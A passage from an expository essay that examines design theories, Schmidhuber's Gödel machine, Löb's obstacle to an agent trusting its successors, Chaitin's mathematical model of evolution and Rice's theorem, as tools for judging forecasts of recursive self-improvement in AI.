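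Hatchuel and Weil had already granted part of this in 2007, when they wrote that C-K theory offers "no automatic recipe" and that no theory can guarantee a tyre without rubber. They claim that designers who place each trial in a C-K model can give a reason for every step and will notice options they would otherwise miss. As evidence they cite projects in companies and laboratories. In one, engineers were developing an engine for Mars that runs on magnesium and carbon dioxide. Using the model, they saw that the missions chosen for testing the idea all rested on a tacit assumption that the vehicle would be a rover, and they moved on to an unexpected kind of vehicle.

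That is a real benefit, but a colleague asking "why a rover?" might have produced it too, and nobody repeated the project without the theory to find out. Choulier and colleagues similarly complain that the published cases include too little about the designers' thinking to credit the theory with the result. They add that it is unclear what observation would refute the theory. *CK, an Engineering Design Theory* (Choulier, Coatanéa and Forest, 2011), published a year later, is milder. It accepts the omissions if the theory's creators settle for a smaller scope, and suggests extending the theory with standard engineering ideas, such as the distinction between what a thing does and how it is built.

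### Suh's two axioms

Nam Suh, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a more prescriptive approach. *The Principles of Design* (1990) sets out his axiomatic design, which starts from a list of functional requirements and a list of design parameters, the features that the designer can set. The independence axiom is that the designer should be able to meet each requirement without affecting the others. The information axiom is that the best design satisfying the first axiom is the one with the least information content.

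A shower has two requirements, a certain flow of water and a certain temperature. One design has separate taps for hot water at 60 °C and cold water at 10 °C. With each tap giving 4 litres a minute, the shower delivers 8 litres a minute at 35 °C. Opening the hot tap to 8 litres a minute increases the total flow to 12 litres a minute, but also raises the temperature to 43 °C. The design is coupled because each tap affects both requirements. A mixer with one control for the proportion of hot water and another for the total flow is uncoupled, and satisfies the independence axiom.

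For a requirement that the design meets with probability p, the information content in bits is

I = log₂(1/p).

If the requirements succeed or fail independently, the designer adds their information contents. Suppose one mixer holds the right temperature 90% of the time and the right flow 80% of the time. Its information content is about 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.47 bits. A second mixer manages 95% on both, for a total of about 0.15 bits, so it is better by Suh's axiom. In this case, following the axiom means choosing the design most likely to work, since the first mixer meets both requirements 72% of the time and the second 90%. To use the formula, the designer needs both mixers, or at least good estimates of how they perform.

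Independence matters more for how fast designs can improve, because it determines how much a designer has to search. If each of the team's 20 training changes affected only one requirement, 21 trial runs would be enough, one with no changes and one for each change alone. With arbitrary coupling, the team may have to try all of the roughly one million combinations. A language model's training text affects nearly everything the model can do, so the real problem is probably much closer to the two taps than to the mixer. Researchers studying why some technologies get cheaper faster than others later found a way to measure this sort of coupling.

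Coupling also makes a single project take longer. *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (Schlick and Demissie, 2011) builds on a model in which x, a list of the work remaining on each task, changes each period by the rule xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁. The table A records how much work on each task creates or leaves over for the others. Suppose two groups each have 100 hours of work, and each hour that one group completes creates half an hour of corrections for the other. After ten rounds, each group has about six minutes of work left. If each hour creates 0.9 hours of corrections, each group has about 35 hours left. At 1.1 hours, each group's work grows to about 259 hours, and the project never ends. One manager in the car industry described this pattern as "we just churn and chase our tails".

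This result gives the speed at which a single project finishes, and Schlick and Demissie checked a version of the model with random disturbances added against data from a German company. But a forecast of RSI would also require that a better tool produced by one project speed up the next, and the equation does not include any way for this to happen.

### How hard the search can be

Braha and Maimon (1998), in *Design as Scientific Problem-Solving*, treat design as a stepwise transformation of descriptions, from requirements to a specification detailed enough to build. At each step the designer compares the tentative design with the tentative requirements and changes one or the other to remove the mismatch, using rules of inference drawn from experience. They liken this to how scientists propose, test and revise theories. Since the process consists of operations on descriptions, one can ask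 how much computation it takes.

They answer that most design optimisation problems are intractable, even when the requirements are precise. Their examples include dividing up an electronic circuit, placing its components on a board and routing the connections between them. The standard versions of these problems are NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but in the worst case, all known methods for finding one take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

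The difficulty of a design problem depends on its conditions, as a simple example shows. A designer has a catalogue of modules, each with a list of functions, and must provide a given set of functions using at most ten modules. With 50 modules in the catalogue, there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten. This is the set cover problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The result requires the limit on the number of modules to be part of the problem and the catalogue to be unrestricted. Without the limit, the problem is trivial because the designer can take every module. If no module has more than two functions, a fast method exists.

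If AI research were intractable in this way, an intelligence explosion would be less likely. For a designer who must try every combination of yes-or-no changes, each additional change doubles the computing needed, so 1,000 times as much computing allows only about ten more changes (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

But NP-completeness is about solving every case exactly, including the hardest, and designers seldom need to do that. Braha and Maimon themselves expect designers to use rules of thumb and accept a satisfactory design, as Simon argued. In machine learning, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. The theorem is correct, but it was a poor guide to what would be practical. People have since trained networks with billions of adjustable numbers, which was possible because they needed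 only a good fit to real data, not a perfect fit to every possible data set.

### What counts as a good design

All of these theories assume that the designer can tell when a design is good. Kryssanov, Tamaki and Kitamura, in *Evolutionary Design*, argue that this assumption undermines the theories. They say that mathematical theories of design yield statements of the form "a design is right if it has property π", where π can be determined formally. But whether a product is good depends on the people who use it, what they take it to mean and circumstances that may change before it goes on sale. They therefore think that a general theory of design is "hardly feasible" without first having a formal and universal definition of a good product. They also doubt that ideal knowledge, of the kind that Yoshikawa's axioms require, is necessary or sufficient for commercial success.

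The objection is strong against a theory that promises the best design for any purpose, but weaker against one that takes a measure as given, as Suh does with his functional requirements. A team can check objectively whether a model solves more programming problems for the same computing bill. The difficulty returns if the team needs to measure how good a model is at improving models, because the obvious test is to let it try, and then somebody has to judge its successors. Any measure the team can apply sooner is a proxy, and a theory built on it describes improvement in the proxy.

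These theories also disappoint because readers want different things from them. Ralph (2013), in *The Sensemaking-Coevolution-Implementation Theory of Software Design*, distinguishes methods, which prescribe an effective way to work; process models, which describe a process; and process theories, which explain how and why a thing changes, whether or not the people involved work well. Ralph holds that nothing can be both a method and a theory. The waterfall model, in which programmers analyse, design, code and test in that order, is a cautionary example. Winston Royce presented the one-way version in 1970 as a straw man, too risky to use, yet textbooks came to treat its phases as an account of how software development works.

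Suh's axioms prescribe how to design, so a designer can follow them without learning how quickly other designers improve. Much of the dispute over C-K theory comes from Hatchuel and Weil's claim that it both describes design and guides it. A forecaster needs a quantitative theory in Ralph's third category, because the forecast depends on how AI laboratories actually work, whether or not their methods are effective.

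C-K theory could at least help someone collect the numbers. Choulier and colleagues mention recording a design process as a possible use for it, though they think its rigid tree would get in the way. Suppose a team spent a year recording each new idea for a training change, the resources needed to test it and whether it helped, then did the same for a year with a stronger model proposing the ideas. If the first year produced 200 ideas and 10 improvements, and the second 2,000 ideas and 20 improvements, the team would know something about how design ability turns into better designs. Hatchuel and Weil's theory does not predict these figures, because it is compatible with any number of improvements.

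## The Gödel machine, which accepts only proved improvements

In the theories of Yoshikawa, Suh, and Hatchuel and Weil, a person designs something and judges whether it is better than what came before. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer program that would redesign its own code and judge the result itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, named the program after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

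### The parts of the machine

The machine runs on a computer that performs one elementary operation per step for a lifetime of T steps. Its initial software has two parts. A problem solver interacts with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and may do so poorly. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites.

"Useful" refers to a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life,

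u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Steps that the machine spends on proofs are steps it could have spent earning reward, so this function already includes the cost of self-improvement.

Schmidhuber puts the premises for the proofs in the initial software as axioms. They specify what each hardware instruction does, which events bring reward, the utility function, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. They also include whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of probability distributions that the environment might follow, and a description of the initial software itself. Software can contain its own description, as shown by quines, the short programs that programmers have long written to print their own complete text.

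The searcher tests small programs that generate proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and gives the most time to the shortest. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something that the machine has just observed in its own memory, so no invalid proof can arise. Each technique also writes a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a target theorem:

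u(run *switchprog* at time t₁) > u(keep the present software at time t₁).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and switching take time too.

### One rewrite

Suppose a machine has a trillion steps left and earns one unit of reward for each problem it solves. Each problem takes 1,000 steps, so the machine can expect about a billion units if we ignore the steps the searcher uses. Multiplying tables of numbers takes 400 of the 1,000 steps.

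A proof technique writes a *switchprog* that would install a different multiplication routine. It uses the hardware axioms and the text of both routines to derive that they give the same answer for every input and that the new one takes only 200 steps, so each problem will take 800 steps after the switch. If installation takes 1,000 steps, the machine can expect about 1.25 billion units after switching.

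This doesn't yet prove the target theorem, because a machine that keeps its present software also keeps searching and may soon find something better. Installing the new routine takes as long as solving one problem, and the faster routine makes up that time in about 4,000 steps. If the searcher would find a replacement within those steps, the machine would do better to wait. The proof must rule this out, for example by working out what the searcher would do in that time. After that, the machine has the same searcher whether or not it switched, and a faster problem solver if it did. Once the proof is complete, the machine waits until t₁ and hands control to *switchprog*.

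Schmidhuber notes that a proof needs to show only which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. His example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. He argues that it may be easy to prove this rewrite worthwhile, because making it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce any alternative. The proof assumes that the designers can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Keeping the present software includes continuing the search, so the target theorem already compares the rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. A small gain that destroyed the chance of a larger one would therefore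 fail the comparison.

The utility function also covers the rest of the machine's life, including each rewrite's effects on later ones, so the machine doesn't need a separate system to improve its improver. It can replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the present one.

In the theorem, "globally optimal" means that a rewrite is better than waiting, not that it produces the best program anyone could write. The theorem also holds for a machine that never rewrites itself, because there are no rewrites to check. A designer could therefore satisfy it by choosing axioms too weak to prove any target theorem.

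Consistency is too weak a condition, because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose reading a number from memory takes one step under the axioms but ten on the actual chip. The machine might prove that it should replace its arithmetic with look-ups in a large table, and slow itself down. The guarantee needs true axioms about the hardware and the environment, which people have to establish by experiment.

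### A Gödel machine for designers

The most direct link between design theory and research on artificial general intelligence is Hein and Condat's *Can Machines Design?* (2018), which combines Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a formal account of creativity. It starts from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between exploratory creativity, which searches a space of ideas under fixed rules, and transformational creativity, which changes the rules. Hein and Condat think these correspond to kinds of generativity that Hatchuel and colleagues distinguish. For example, giving a house a red roof would be exploratory, while no longer requiring a tyre to be made of rubber would be transformational.

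In their "design Gödel machine", the problem solver explores possible designs using a design language, rules for which designs are permissible, and "design sequences", the orders in which it takes steps such as joining two components. The proof searcher can transform this framework by adopting new rules or sequences if it proves that they will bring higher utility. For example, a machine that designs lamps might start with the rule that every lamp has a battery or a mains cable. It could drop the rule to allow solar cells only if it proved that the resulting lamps would earn more reward.

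Hein and Condat outline a version of the Gödel machine for designing complex hardware and software. Its axioms would describe a formal modelling language, design operations (such as adding detail, combining parts and checking against requirements) and facts about particular things, such as that a car has a motor and wheels. The machine could revise its requirements when the environment responds badly to a design that meets them. This improves on General Design Theory, which Reich criticised for assuming that the designer starts with a complete specification.

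Most of this is still a sketch. Hein and Condat built no such machine, and they think a practical one would need a fuller formal framework for systems engineering than any that existed at the time. They leave open how to define the combination of physical parts and give no example of a target theorem about a design. To prove that solar lamps would earn more, the machine would need axioms about sunlight, materials and customers. It would also need a way to come up with solar cells, which the scheme leaves to the proof searcher's initial search strategy. By default, their measure of a proposed change is 1 if the machine has the required proof and 0 if not, so it doesn't distinguish a small improvement from a large one.

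### Improvements that the machine would miss

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Some of these may be statements that a particular rewrite is useful, and the machine has to ignore such rewrites however much computing power it has. Rice's theorem, on the limits of deciding what programs do, gives a related result. Schmidhuber accepts this, but argues that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That is true of people who also insist on proof, but engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests, and many of these changes turn out well.

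The time needed to find proofs is a more immediate problem. Schmidhuber shows that if some proof technique would find a proof in n steps, his searcher needs at most about n/P steps, where P is the share of its time that it allots to that technique. He calls this an optimal order of complexity, because P doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. But if a technique consists of 20 instructions from a language with 50, P is only 1/50²⁰, or about one in 10³⁴. If that technique runs for 1,000 steps, the bound on the search time is about 300 billion years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

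Schmidhuber knows that such constants are enormous, and designed the machine so that it could prove and install a faster searcher, but the slow searcher must still find the first such proof. He suggests giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms so that it doesn't have to rediscover them, and leaves open which ones to choose.

For a team that maintains a language model, the faster multiplication routine is a good candidate for proof, but a cleaner mix of training text is not, because nobody has axioms that connect training text with ability. Experiments can help, since the machine may use its observations as premises. After 30 successful trial runs, it might prove that the cleaner text has positive expected value. But the step from past trials to the next run depends on the probability distributions in its axioms. The proof therefore shows that the change is a good bet according to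 the beliefs its designers gave it, and the team already makes bets of this kind without a proof.

### Löb's theorem

The machine faces a further obstacle when it considers a successor that also relies on proofs. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. For any statement P, if such a system T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T also proves P.

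By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. For example, if T proved that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the implication for every P, even though the implication only expresses confidence in T's proofs.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then P". Suppose T proves that if P is provable, then P is true. We can then reason inside T as follows.

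1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", because that is the same sentence.
2. If L is provable, then so is the statement that L is provable, because T can check the proof.
3. Putting these together, if L is provable, then P is provable.
4. By the supposition, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P.

The last line is L, so T proves L. T can also prove that L is provable, and P follows from these two facts.

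### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It knows that the successor will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the original agent needs the premise "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", and by Löb's theorem T cannot prove this in general.

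The agent could still read and accept the successor's proofs one at a time, but it can't approve proofs it hasn't seen. If it has to read every proof, it loses much of the advantage of having a successor that thinks faster.

This difficulty affects Schmidhuber's own example of doubling the speed of the proof searcher. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. The obvious reason to expect good rewrites is that the machine will have proved them good, but Löb's theorem prevents it from assuming in general that what it proves is true. There may be another proof in particular cases, and a faster multiplication routine avoids the difficulty because it helps whatever the machine proves later. The obstacle is therefore most serious for improvements in the capacity to improve, the kind that RSI needs. Schmidhuber is right that one target theorem covers all later self-modifications,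 but this makes the theorem harder to prove.

In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares asked more broadly how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on the difficulty of writing characters cleverer than their author. An agent that could predict everything its successor would do would have little need of the successor, so it has to judge the successor without such predictions.

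The Alignment Forum's page on *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to expect it to play to win. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent may reason about "every action the successor takes", but not about a list of particular actions.

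Deep Blue's programmers could form their expectation from the way it worked, before it had played a game. Such reasoning would be especially valuable for machines that design better than people do, because they have no record to judge by. But although the programmers knew that Deep Blue chose its moves in order to win, they had to let it play to find out how strong it was.

### Ways round the obstacle

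The simplest remedy is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₂ can then approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. This allows only a fixed number of upgrades, and each generation can prove less than its parent, though it may think faster. If the first agent uses T₁₀₀, its descendant 100 generations later uses T₀ and can't approve a successor that also uses T₀.

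Another approach restricts the environment. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that for a particular class of causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove certain basic facts about their surroundings. The real world may not meet these conditions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, emphasise that an actual agent is a physical part of its environment, so its model of the world has to fit inside the world and must leave things out. A Gödel machine's axioms have to fit inside the world too, so they must also leave things out.

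Agents might also accept high probability instead of proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system that assigns probabilities to statements can be almost exactly right about its own probabilities. But they proved only that such probabilities exist, and gave no practical method for calculating them.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. It sketches theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest, an agent chooses in a single calculation what it will do in every possible situation. If results depend only on its behaviour, not on how it arrives at that behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already settled all its future actions isn't trusting a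 later self to work anything out.

They also consider an agent that decides about one situation at a time. For this agent, they have to assume that its separate decisions don't undermine each other, although such decisions sometimes do. Suppose an agent must press a button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4.50 to it and green only $1. It may therefore press red twice, and would gain by modifying itself to press green. Demski and colleagues concede that excluding such cases comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

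Their theorems are about agents that do not want to change, which matters for safety because we would like a careful AI to stay careful. But because the theorems assume that only behaviour counts, an agent gains nothing by reaching the same decisions faster, which is a large part of the purpose of self-improvement.

A fixed checker outside the system avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that users can modify while it is running. The interpreter accepts a modification only if Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It accepted a change that makes (2 3 4) evaluate to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result. A language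 model can propose both the change and the proof, because people need to trust only the small checker. This also eases the search problem, since proposals no longer have to come from blind enumeration.

The interpreter never has to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, because people have decided to trust Lean. This comes with a weaker guarantee, since Amin's condition ensures that a change does not harm existing programs but not that it is useful. Users can also alter the rules for accepting changes, but only through a further check one level up. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that self-modification always needs something like this, because a change counts as a change to the same system only relative to something it leaves unchanged.

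### The introspection threshold

In the 1940s John von Neumann asked why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. He concluded that there is a critical level of complexity, below which machines can build only simpler machines. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar threshold for RSI, under which a system can sustain RSI without human help only if it can simulate its own workings. They call this ability introspection.

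Zhang and colleagues build their formal model on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a programmer can always write a program that obtains its own text and simulates itself for a limited number of steps. They add an evaluator, which scores the simulation, and a modifier, which uses the score to rewrite the program's text. The rewritten program then repeats the process.

Zhang and colleagues state the threshold as a conjecture. They prove that a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite itself in every possible way must contain a description of itself and an interpreter for that description. But a system may keep improving for a long time without being able to rewrite every part of itself, and it doesn't have to be self-contained. An AI model at a company can read its training code from the company's files, and Zhang and colleagues grant that a system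 that gets its code from outside doesn't need this structure. They reply that such a system isn't autonomous, but the loop that forecasters worry about needn't be autonomous in this sense.

The formal model's threshold is also very low. A short program whose modifier only adds blank lines to its text has the required structure but will never improve. Zhang and colleagues accept that the structure doesn't guarantee better performance. Their completeness theorem is an existence result, which shows that such programs can reach any program in finitely many modifications but not that they improve. In one construction, the modifier replaces a block of text with every possible string in turn, starting with the shortest, and the evaluator accepts every change. Trying every string of up to 100 eight-bit characters this way takes more than 10²⁴⁰ rounds.

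Zhang and colleagues also claim that Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee carries over to their programs. This holds only if one replaces the evaluator with a proof checker and the modifier with Schmidhuber's proof searcher, which makes the program a Gödel machine. The guarantee still requires true axioms, though Zhang and colleagues too ask only that the axioms be consistent. They say that the version that evaluates itself by a limited simulation inevitably gives up global optimality.

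They survey existing language models and find partial self-knowledge but not full introspection. They also note that models asked to refine their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. This fits the conjecture, but they mention a separate cause of stagnation, which is that models deteriorate when trained on other models' output. Supporting the threshold would require comparing systems that differ only in introspection.

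### Guarantees without a rate

In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says that in a certain sense his machines formalise Good's remarks about an intelligence explosion. They formalise a machine that redesigns itself, but his theorems don't establish how much each improvement adds to the ability to make the next, which is the premise missing from Good's argument. The optimality theorem would hold both for a Gödel machine that found a faster multiplication routine in its first hour and nothing afterwards, and for one that found an equally large improvement every hour for a year.

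The bound on search time is the closest Schmidhuber comes to a rate result. It limits the searcher's time relative to that of the best proof technique for the job, but it doesn't give the time that technique would take.

Zhang and colleagues cite a different candidate, a result by Matt Mahoney that limits self-improving programs to logarithmic growth. If a program develops without randomness or outside input, anyone can reconstruct its millionth version from the first version and the number 1,000,000. A million generations therefore add only about 20 bits to the length of the program's shortest description. This limit is real, but it applies to information rather than ability. A program can become much faster, or far better at chess, without its shortest description getting longer.

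Insisting on proof can also slow improvement. If 10 of the team's 20 training changes would help but nobody can prove it, a machine that demands proof adopts none of them, while one that tests changes by training small models might find most of the 10. Later researchers have generally preferred testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving them, and Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, set out to improve such systems in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

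## Chaitin's evolving programs and the limits of computation

Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician then at IBM, wanted a mathematical version of Darwin's theory, with software in place of living organisms. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) studies how quickly a program improves if it tries random changes and keeps every one that raises its score. Chaitin proved that improvements keep coming and proved an upper limit on how many tries they take, whereas Schmidhuber's theorems hold even for a machine that never finds an improvement.

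Chaitin's model contains a single program, which outputs a whole number. The larger the number, the fitter the program. At each step a random mutation produces a new program, which replaces the old one only if it outputs a larger number.

In Chaitin's earlier work, mutations changed a few bits of the program at a time, and he couldn't prove that improvements would accumulate. In 2010 he allowed a mutation to be any program that takes the current program as input and outputs a new one. A mutation n bits long has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Short mutations are therefore common, even if they change the program a great deal. For example, applying the mutation "output 10 to the power of the current number" three times to a program that outputs 1 produces programs that output 10, then 10 billion, then a 1 followed by 10 billion zeros.

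### The Busy Beaver function

Chaitin measures progress on a scale based on the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Radó considered Turing machines, idealised computers with a fixed number of internal states that read and write symbols on an endless tape. He asked for the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take, starting from a blank tape, if it eventually halts. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) that the answer for five states is 47,176,870, the first new value in more than 40 years.

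Chaitin's version counts bits instead of states. BB(N) is the largest whole number that any program of at most N bits can output.

No program can compute BB(N) for every N. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. With a few extra instructions, it would compute BB(1,000,000) and output that number plus one. It would still be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would output a larger number than any program of up to a million bits can, which is a contradiction. By a similar argument, BB(N) eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute, including the towers of powers of ten in the example.

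### Three speeds of improvement

Chaitin worked out how many mutations it takes to reach a score of about BB(N). The slowest method is exhaustive search, which tries mutations until one replaces the current program, whatever it is, with the best N-bit program. That mutation has to contain the new program, so it is about N bits long and comes up about once in 2ᴺ tries.

The faster ways use Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses will halt. In his model, a program can contain a slightly low estimate of Ω. It runs all possible programs side by side until the combined probability of those that have halted reaches the estimate, then outputs how many have halted. A closer estimate makes the program run longer and output a larger number, and N correct binary digits of Ω give a number close to BB(N). If the estimate is too high, the program never halts.

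Suppose Ω is 0.63 and the estimate starts at 0. The mutation M₁ adds 1/2, which gives 0.5. This is below Ω, so the new program halts with a larger number and replaces the old one. M₂ adds 1/4, which would give 0.75. This is above Ω, so the new program never halts and the old one stays. M₃ adds 1/8 to 0.5 and gives 0.625, another improvement. After three tries, the first three binary digits of Ω are correct. Applying the mutations in this order reaches about BB(N) in about N tries.

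Chaitin calls this "intelligent design" and names himself as the designer. The order of the mutations is the same whatever Ω is, so he needs to know only the method, not the answer. A designer who already knew the best N-bit program could install it with one mutation. He argues that each verdict on a mutation can reveal only one binary digit of Ω, because the digits have no description shorter than themselves.

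Random mutations arrive in no particular order, but Chaitin shows that this slows the process surprisingly little. To specify Mₖ, a program needs some fixed instructions and the number k, which takes slightly more than log₂k bits. Mₖ therefore comes up about once in every k tries, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. The process has to wait for M₁, then M₂, and so on up to M_N. Mutations that arrive too early do no harm, because the program keeps its score and they will come up again. Ignoring those factors, the waits add up to about 1 + 2 + … + N, or roughly N²/2.

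| Process | Tries to reach about BB(N) | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | about 2ᴺ | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |
| Random mutations, keeping each improvement | between N² and N³ | 400 to 8,000 | 1,600 to 64,000 |
| Mutations in the best order | about N | 20 | 40 |

*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (Martin-Delgado, 2011) gives the range from N² to N³, which is a loose restatement of Chaitin's result. Chaitin's bound is N²(log N)¹⁺ᵉ, where e is any small positive number, so it grows only slightly faster than N². At N = 20, the logarithmic factor multiplies 400 by about four. Chaitin's bound is also only an upper bound. He has not proved that random mutations are slower than the best order, and lists this as an open problem.

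At the language-model team's pace of 1,000 tries a day, an exhaustive search over 2²⁰ candidates would take nearly three years, while 8,000 tries would take eight days and 20 tries about half an hour.

These figures leave out constants, which may be large. If the fixed instructions in Mₖ take 50 bits, every wait is about 10¹⁵ times as long. Random evolution would then beat an exhaustive search that had no such overhead only when N was above about 60.

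### What the rate measures

Chaitin's theorem is one of the few results that give a rate for open-ended improvement. It guarantees about √t bits of progress after t tries, or about 100 bits after 10,000 tries and 1,000 bits after a million. Progress measured in bits slows down, because each new bit takes longer than the last, but the number that the program outputs grows faster than any computable function. Whether this counts as an explosion depends on the scale, and Chaitin chose his for mathematical reasons.

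Improvements in Chaitin's model accumulate because the estimate of Ω preserves earlier gains. They aren't recursive, though, because a fitter program is no better at finding the next mutation. The probability of each mutation is the same for a program that outputs 1 as for one that outputs BB(1,000). In Good's argument, by contrast, a better machine is also better at designing machines.

Chaitin's model contains a small philosophers' stone, a mutation he calls M* that turns any halting program into one that outputs a larger number. The improvement may be as little as 1, so reaching BB(N) with M* alone could take about BB(N) steps. A method that improves every design is therefore easy to find if the score is simple enough, but it can be useless if the improvements are too slow.

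Chaitin also considers other ways of scoring programs. In one variant, the programs compute functions, and the fittest is the one whose function grows fastest. Nesting loops inside loops allows faster growth, and a single mutation can add another layer to any program, so the depth increases by one at roughly regular intervals. In another variant, the programs name infinite ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite. For this variant, Chaitin can prove only the 2ᴺ bound, and he suspects that improvements may not accumulate at all. Extending his N² result to another score, such as skill at AI research, would therefore require a new proof.

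### The oracle

Deciding whether to keep a mutated program in Chaitin's model requires knowing whether the program will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program. Chaitin therefore assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer.

The model uses the oracle to reject mutated programs that never produce a number and to discard mutations that themselves run for ever. Chaitin thinks it is fine for a proof to exploit the first use but "questionable" to exploit the second. He presents the paper as a progress report, and still calls the theory "embryonic" in *An Algorithmic God* (Chaitin, 2015).

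Under Mahoney's limit, a self-improving program without randomness or outside input gains only about 20 bits in a million generations. Chaitin's program gains about 1,000 bits in a million tries because the oracle supplies information about Ω that no computation could.

A time limit can replace the oracle. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) describes a proof by Felipe Abrahão for programs and mutations with limited running time. The programs reach n bits of complexity, measured under a similar limit, after about n²(log n)² mutations. An ordinary computer can in principle check whether a program finishes in time, so the N² result doesn't depend entirely on an oracle.

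But both bounds count mutations, not computing time. In Chaitin's model, a program that outputs a number near BB(N) by counting halted programs takes at least that many steps to run. Radó's five-state machine runs for 47 million steps, and the values for more states are far larger, so 400 tries would take a very long time.

Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) reports a proof that Chaitin's model meets a formal definition of open-ended evolution and that no decidable system with computable dynamics can meet it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result: a system that only revises itself stays at its original level of computing power unless it gains something like an oracle. The survey concludes that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different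 claims. A system could far exceed human ability while still computing only what an ordinary computer can.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result about halting to other properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, such as giving the answer 1 to a certain question. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

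Whether a program is better than the present one depends on its behaviour. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that an automatic gate that has to accept or reject every proposed update will get some of them wrong. In their simplest case, a program is good if it outputs 1, and the present program outputs 0. The proposed program contains a copy of the gate and runs it on this same proposal. If the gate accepts, the program outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, the program outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

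Moser and colleagues show that a gate that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, because an ordinary program could compute the gate's probabilities and give its more likely answer. They further show that no procedure can always find a good update on a list that contains some, even if it can read the program that generated the list.

These theorems concern gates that must be right about every possible program. They leave plenty of room for useful tests.

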